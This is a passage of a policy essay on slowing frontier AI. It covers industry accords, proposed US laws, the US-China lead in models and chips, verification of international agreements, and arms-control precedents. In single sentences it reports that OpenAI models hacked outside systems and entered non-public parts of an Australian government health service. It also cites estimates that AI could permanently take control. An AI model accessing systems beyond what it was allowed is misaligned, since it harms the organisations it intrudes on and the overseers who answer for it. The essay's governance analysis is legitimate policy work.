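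Trump signed the accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. It leaves open whether the measures will be put into law later.

None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. The board's committee could hold a model back until staff fixed a problem, but a company with working controls could improve its models as fast as it liked. The accord also sets no common standard for how safe a model must be, so two companies could comply while accepting very different risks.

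*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That weakens Sacks's case for leaving safety to the companies. It also suggests that the most helpful layer could be a board committee that hears such warnings directly, because executives would find it harder to ignore.

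### Who could block a model, and on what evidence

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. The rules would require outside testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, covering four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Either a public agency or private evaluators authorised by the government could run the tests. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

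Anthropic was more cautious in a bill it circulated privately in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

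By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises the five principles he set out for legislation:

1. Labs assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release or stop an internal training run.
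3. Embedded evaluators check that each lab's safety practices work as described.
4. A waiting period limits how quickly labs can use new models to build better ones.
5. A qualified agency can hold back models that pass a threshold of capability without matching safety and security.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. He points out that OpenAI's essay of the same day mentions no role for government and no way to enforce the limits it proposes.

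| Proposal | Who could hold back a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The government, after outside testing | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The government, if it persuades a court | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei, November | A government agency, through a defined process | Capability above a threshold without matching safeguards |
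| OpenAI, November | Nobody named | Capability beyond what the company's safeguards can handle |
| AI Futures Project, limits on computing power or on newer models | The government, using auditors | The company has exceeded the limit, whether or not its model looks dangerous |
| AI Futures Project, limit on risk | The government, using several assessors | Estimated risk above a set level |

What the government must prove could decide whether a law ever slows a developer. Suppose assessors think an unfinished model has a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control within a year. Under the October draft, the government would probably lose in court, because a 5% chance spread over a year is hard to call imminent. Evidence as uncertain as METR's findings at Anthropic would rarely persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent. Under Amodei's November principles, the government could stop the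 training run if the model had passed the threshold and the lab's safeguards fell short.

A lower bar also makes mistakes and abuse easier. An agency could stop a harmless model or favour a company the president likes. This danger is realistic, since the administration cut Anthropic off from federal work after their dispute over military uses of AI. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The AI Futures Project points out that a fixed limit on computing power leaves officials less room for favouritism than an estimate of risk does.

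The group would start with the simplest rule and move to better ones as the government learned to run them. The first could be a temporary pause on training, with companies required to use all their computing power to serve customers. Later rules would let some training resume, and a limit on risk would come last. In the group's illustrative example, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control, and a national limit on risk could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group supports national rules but thinks they might still leave a large risk.

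The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further than any of these frameworks. A ban removes the need to decide how much risk is acceptable, but someone still has to define which systems count as superintelligent, ideally before a lab builds one. Margaret Mitchell raised the same objection to the 2023 pause letter, which didn't define its limit.

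### State laws and liability

Amodei's November essay also takes positions on state law and company liability, which affect present harms as much as extinction risk. He wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. That position is evidence against Gebru's charge that companies warn of catastrophe to escape liability, at least in Anthropic's case. But the October draft's limits on state law are evidence for it.

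Mowshowitz agrees on both points but would accept federal limits on state rules about content labels, deepfakes and child safety. People who put present harms first would have good reason to oppose that compromise, because it could replace California's child-safety law on chatbots with a weak federal one in exchange for tougher rules on frontier training.

### The case against a joint slowdown

Opponents most often say that the leading companies are asking for protection from competition. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, speaking for himself, that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers that "will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Critics of corporate power make the same accusation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the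 AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The objection is strongest against a private agreement, because four companies that could legally discuss how fast to improve their products might easily go on to discuss prices or customers. It is weaker against a law, which needs no antitrust exemption and can exclude small firms. Amodei's June proposal, for instance, would apply only above a threshold of computing power. But any start-up that wanted to overtake the leading companies would have to cross that threshold, and it would find the audits harder to afford than they would.

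Whether a rule protects the leader also depends on its design. If each lab may spend 15% of its computing power on capability research, the lab with the most chips keeps its advantage. A capability threshold instead stops the leader first and gives its rivals time to catch up.

Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that regulation "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Regulation could protect the big labs if it is mild or ruin them if it is severe, but a single proposal is unlikely to do both. A complete halt to AI sales might well bankrupt a lab, but the leading proposals let labs keep selling existing models.

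Jensen Huang, who has told the industry to run as fast as it can, said at the signing of the accord that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". He is partly right. Customers can reward safety in ordinary products, as they do in Tsoy's model, but they cannot do so after a catastrophe that kills them. Huang has also disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open models, and he has a commercial interest in the outcome. Parekh expects a cap on computing power to reduce demand for chips directly, which a capability threshold would not. If the cap covered only research, Nvidia might lose less than this suggests, because labs could use the same chips to serve customers.

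A third objection is about state power. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) warns that the bill would bring "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". The free-market think tank's concern is reasonable when it comes to enforcement, because officials cannot enforce a limit on training without inspecting computing records, and the power to inspect them could outlast the danger. But a rule that covers a few frontier labs needs far less surveillance than one that covers everyone with a powerful computer.

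Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, overstates Amodei's isolation in describing a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his proposals. OpenAI published similar aims within hours, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, supported Amodei on state laws and liability. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree more about who should enforce a limit than about whether there should be one.

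### Voters and the new Congress

In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, a clear majority opposed building superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe. This suggests that many Americans would accept some restraint. It doesn't show that they would support a particular cap or an agency with power to stop training, or that they would vote for a candidate who promised either. In the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, AI ranked low among the problems people cared about.

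In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres also won, in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Those campaigns were about present harms. A governor who restricts data centres has not necessarily endorsed slower AI, although a shortage of computing power could slow it anyway. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, which may make politicians less afraid of regulating the industry.

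From January 2027, Democrats will control which bills come to a vote. Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. He has preferred to let the companies regulate themselves, so a federal limit on the pace of AI development remains unlikely unless he changes his mind or Congress attaches one to a bill he wants.

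States can pass laws without the president's signature, and Amodei says he intends his principles to apply to state laws too. California, for example, could add a waiting period or a capability threshold to Senate Bill 53. Because many AI companies are based there, the change could affect several leading labs at once. Opponents would probably challenge it in court, and a future federal law could override it.

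## Slowing development across countries

An American law would bind only labs in the United States, and critics often object that China would take the lead while those labs waited. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly for this reason. In November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

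The objection combines several checkable claims: Chinese models are close behind, China has enough computing power to overtake, its leaders want to race, and theft or published models would close any remaining gap. It also assumes that a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of racing. That is plausible for someone who expects developers to control powerful AI and fears what a dictatorship would do with it, but the builder's nationality hardly matters to someone who expects nobody to control it.

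### The lead in models

Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so outsiders can easily test them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long such models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a similar estimate from Mozilla. The gap had looked smaller in October. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) notes that Kimi scored 55 on one index of benchmarks, while the best American model scored 58 and three others scored 53.

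The true gap is probably longer than 93 days, because American labs keep their strongest models to themselves for a while. For example, a Chinese lab nearly matched the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models about eight months after Anthropic first had them. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, but outsiders know little about them.

The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs halted, because much of China's progress comes from methods discovered in America and from *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by America alone would gain about six months.

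Like a company, a country that stops alone can delay dangerous AI by no more than the length of its lead. If American labs slow to half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed, the American labs lose half a month of their lead every month, so a three-month lead lasts six months.

| Estimate of the American lead | Longest complete halt | Longest period at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days, from public models (Raschka) | 3 months | 6 months |
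| 4 to 8 months (AI Futures Project) | 4 to 8 months | 8 to 16 months |
| About 6 months (Scher and colleagues) | 6 months | 1 year |
| About a year, if Chinese labs have no new American work to copy (AI Futures Project) | 1 year | Less than 2 years, because they would still have some |

Slowing to half speed delays development no longer than a halt does. If American labs have a three-month lead and work at half speed, China catches up after six months, when the labs have made three months of progress and the delay is three months. A government that wanted to stay ahead would have to end the slowdown before China caught up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but only the most generous estimate of the lead allows even one year. Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that international coordination is probably required.

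An American slowdown could still be useful as a first move. The AI Futures Project points out that China might follow, and that American labs could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. But American officials would have to notice the danger in time, which would be hard if China kept its strongest models secret.

### The lead in computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Even if all the others had been in China, it would have had only about a third as much computing power as the United States.

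China also has trouble getting the best chips. Bessent said the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy. Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own, which he thought were "probably many years behind". He was defending export controls at the time, so he may have been too confident in his estimate.

A gap in chips can be roughly converted into a delay. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a country with a third of America's computing power could match today's American models in about a year without adding chips. A country with a tenth would need about two years. If either country also doubled its chips every year, these delays would shrink to about 7 and 15 months, respectively.

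Those waits are longer than the 93 days Raschka measured, for two reasons. No lab uses a whole country's chips to train one model, so a Chinese lab with a good share of China's chips may not be far behind a single American one. Copying a discovery also takes less time than making it.

The lag in models shows how soon a follower can reach a point that the leader has already passed. If American labs stopped, there would be nobody left to follow, and computing power would matter more. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 conversation, Amodei argued that more chips produce a better model however cheap AI becomes. Chips matter even more once AI does much of the research, because a lab needs them to run thousands of automated researchers and their experiments.

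Someone who compares only American and Chinese models will conclude that the United States can hardly slow down, while someone who compares the two countries' chips will think it has more time. Both could be partly right. China might catch up within months and then advance more slowly than American labs would have. In that case, a long American slowdown would still delay dangerous AI, although Chinese companies would be in the lead when it arrived.

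### Theft and published models

A country that stole an American model's weights would immediately close the gap in models, but having fewer chips would still limit how many copies it could run. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined state, so racing to superhuman AI could give China the same AI soon afterwards. It argues that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security might leave the United States with a bigger lead when it reaches superhuman AI. This is a good reply to the China objection only if the labs improve their security before the slowdown uses up their lead.

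Openly published American models help China less than people might expect. Raschka puts the best of them, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier and 84 days behind the Chinese model Kimi. A leading Chinese lab might still learn a technique from Ergo, but it already has a better model. Published Chinese models complicate an international agreement because they give every other country a starting point about three months behind the frontier.

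Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in mid-November. Controls like these may lengthen the American lead, but they also encourage China to build a chip industry that outsiders can't easily monitor, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

### What Chinese leaders have said

Xi Jinping has sounded more cautious about AI than Donald Trump. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said in September that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But Xi's statement doesn't commit China to developing AI more slowly.

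Chinese state media and commentators treated the summit as a sign of American weakness. They said Washington had asked for talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. Researchers at Fudan University, who don't speak for the government, wrote in June that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. They warned that a pause led by companies could become a tool of competition between states.

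All this suggests that Chinese leaders want to catch up and don't want Americans to write the rules. It doesn't show that they would race to superintelligence whatever the risk. American officials have given Beijing similar reasons for suspicion. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

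### The incident hotline

The same summit produced a modest agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, dated 25 and 26 September. The statements set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details.

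The hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian government health service in June. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials might think the United States had attacked them, and a quick call could correct that. But neither government has said publicly who would staff the hotline, which incidents it would cover, or what should happen after a warning. The hotline also depends on the lab noticing what its model has done.

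Bessent expected the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he planned for the two countries to share methods of testing models. China's public summary didn't mention testing. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi had said something similar in 2024 about the decision to use nuclear weapons.

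None of these agreements limits how capable AI becomes. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to start talking regularly before something goes wrong. Regular talks would also help with a more ambitious agreement. Scher and colleagues propose one that would start with confidence-building and transparency and add limits later, as governments have usually done in arms control.

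### Checking that the other side complies

Neither government would slow down without a way to verify that the other was doing the same. Inspectors would need to check chips, data centres, training runs and the people who do the research, because each check misses some kinds of cheating.

**Counting and locating chips.** A frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory. Older chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose that governments search for them using sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and signs of unusual electricity use. Under their proposal, nobody could keep computing hardware equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

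That limit makes sense given how fast the chips run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second in realistic use. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the proposal bans training, while a thousand hidden chips would need only 12 days. A search that missed a fraction of one per cent of a country's chips could therefore leave enough to train a banned model, though a small one by frontier standards.

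**Inspecting data centres.** Inspectors with continuing access could see whether a site's chips were training a new model or serving customers. Scher and colleagues want to replace much of this inspection with tamper-resistant devices on the chips, but reliable versions don't yet exist. The AI Futures Project suggests installing devices to monitor a data centre's network and altering chips so that they can only run existing models. It thinks software checks may be enough for a company but not for a state, which can tamper with the hardware. Inspectors can't check a site that nobody has found, and governments would be reluctant to open military ones. Fudan University notes that leading AI work is moving onto classified American networks, which would make inspection harder.

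**Monitoring training runs.** Inspectors could check a run's size and whether it used approved methods. Developers could evade inspection by splitting a large run into small ones or passing off training as ordinary use. Training and use already overlap, since labs have models solve problems and then train them on the best answers. An inspector might see a model answering questions without learning that the answers would train its successor. Better algorithms also make small runs more powerful. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would accomplish as much as one 27 times larger does now.

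**Protecting informants.** Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so a large secret project would be hard to staff without anyone noticing. But a researcher who reported a secret Chinese project would risk prison, and an American who reported a classified one might too. Asylum would help those who could leave. A small team of loyal researchers could still escape notice.

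Researchers at Fudan University doubt that any of this would work. They argue that missile silos are visible, whereas a company can train AI secretly in a private data centre, and thousands of start-ups and universities also do AI research. But frontier training needs large data centres, which are quite visible, so the argument about secrecy is stronger for algorithms than for big training runs. The researchers also warn that AI could go through several generations while governments negotiate, which is a good reason to develop the checks before negotiations begin.

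### A ban and a slower race

Two groups have proposed detailed agreements. The one by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out the plan's main principles, and Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes its economic rules.

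| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Plan A (AI Futures Project) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Banned above 10²⁴ operations; needs approval above 10²² | Continues, but without rapid, automated self-improvement |
| Research | Forbidden if it leads towards superintelligence or weakens the checks | Allowed, but frontier data centres must publish their work |
| Chips | Monitored sites for all but very small groups of chips | Governments auction permits for new computing power and robots |
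| Who must join | The United States and China first, then almost every country | The United States and China, with companies in several countries reaching a similar level |
| If someone cheats | Diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then disruption of the project | The rival can destroy computing power built since the deal |
| When it ends | When scientists have a long record of solving alignment problems | Superintelligence arrives around 2040 |

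The draft agreement would stop companies from training general models on the scale of those they already sell. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the agreement's limit. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still make specialised ones, for self-driving cars for example. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would cost the industry money and give up America's lead.

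It must also restrict research, because a limit on chips alone would weaken every year as algorithms improved. Plan A takes the opposite approach and makes discoveries public. A company then gains little by racing for a secret advantage, and outsiders can spot dangerous methods. But publication helps anyone outside the deal who has enough hidden chips to use the discoveries, so Plan A depends heavily on finding those chips.

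The plans also respond differently to cheating. Suppose China trained a forbidden model at a secret site. Under the draft agreement, the United States could impose sanctions and eventually sabotage the site. That threat may work against a small country, but attacking a nuclear power's data centre could start a war. Under Plan A, the United States could destroy the data centres that China had built since the deal, and China could do the same in return. The prospect of these losses might discourage either country from openly leaving the deal. Destroying the data centres would also prevent much of the compute overhang, since it would eliminate the chips built up during the deal. But it would leave the secret site intact, and neither government would readily sacrifice its own data centres over a small or doubtful violation.

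*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies another gap in Plan A. The plan describes in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but gives no procedure for deciding together which uses to allow. If American inspectors considered a Chinese experiment dangerous and China disagreed, the plan's only remedy would be to destroy the chips. The draft agreement has a governing council, but it could easily deadlock because it has only two founding members.

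Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that under both plans, China would want access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that preserved a clear American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Even perfect inspections wouldn't settle that dispute. The two governments would be more likely to compromise if they feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other, but their public statements don't yet suggest that they do.

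Lifland would accept either design, but he wants to pause AI research first to show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent, and researchers at Fudan University note that Anthropic has cited it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited declared bases at short notice, and each side stationed people outside one of the other's missile factories for years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

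Inspectors could count AI chips at a small number of factories, as they could with those missiles. But the superpowers gave up weapons that earned them no money, while chips earn a great deal. A few hidden missiles also mattered little because both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons. A few thousand hidden chips could matter much more, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous over time.

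The Biological Weapons Convention shows how restraint can fail. It took effect in 1975 without inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, partly behind a network of civilian laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

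Research on AI algorithms is more like the biology than the missiles, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and much of it has harmless uses. The Soviet case also suggests that informants may come forward far too late, since Pasechnik defected 14 years after the convention took effect. Unlike a germ laboratory, though, an AI project would probably need large numbers of chips to turn a forbidden discovery into a dangerous system, so limits on chips are the more promising place to start. Those limits would have to be strict enough to work even if some of the forbidden research continued.
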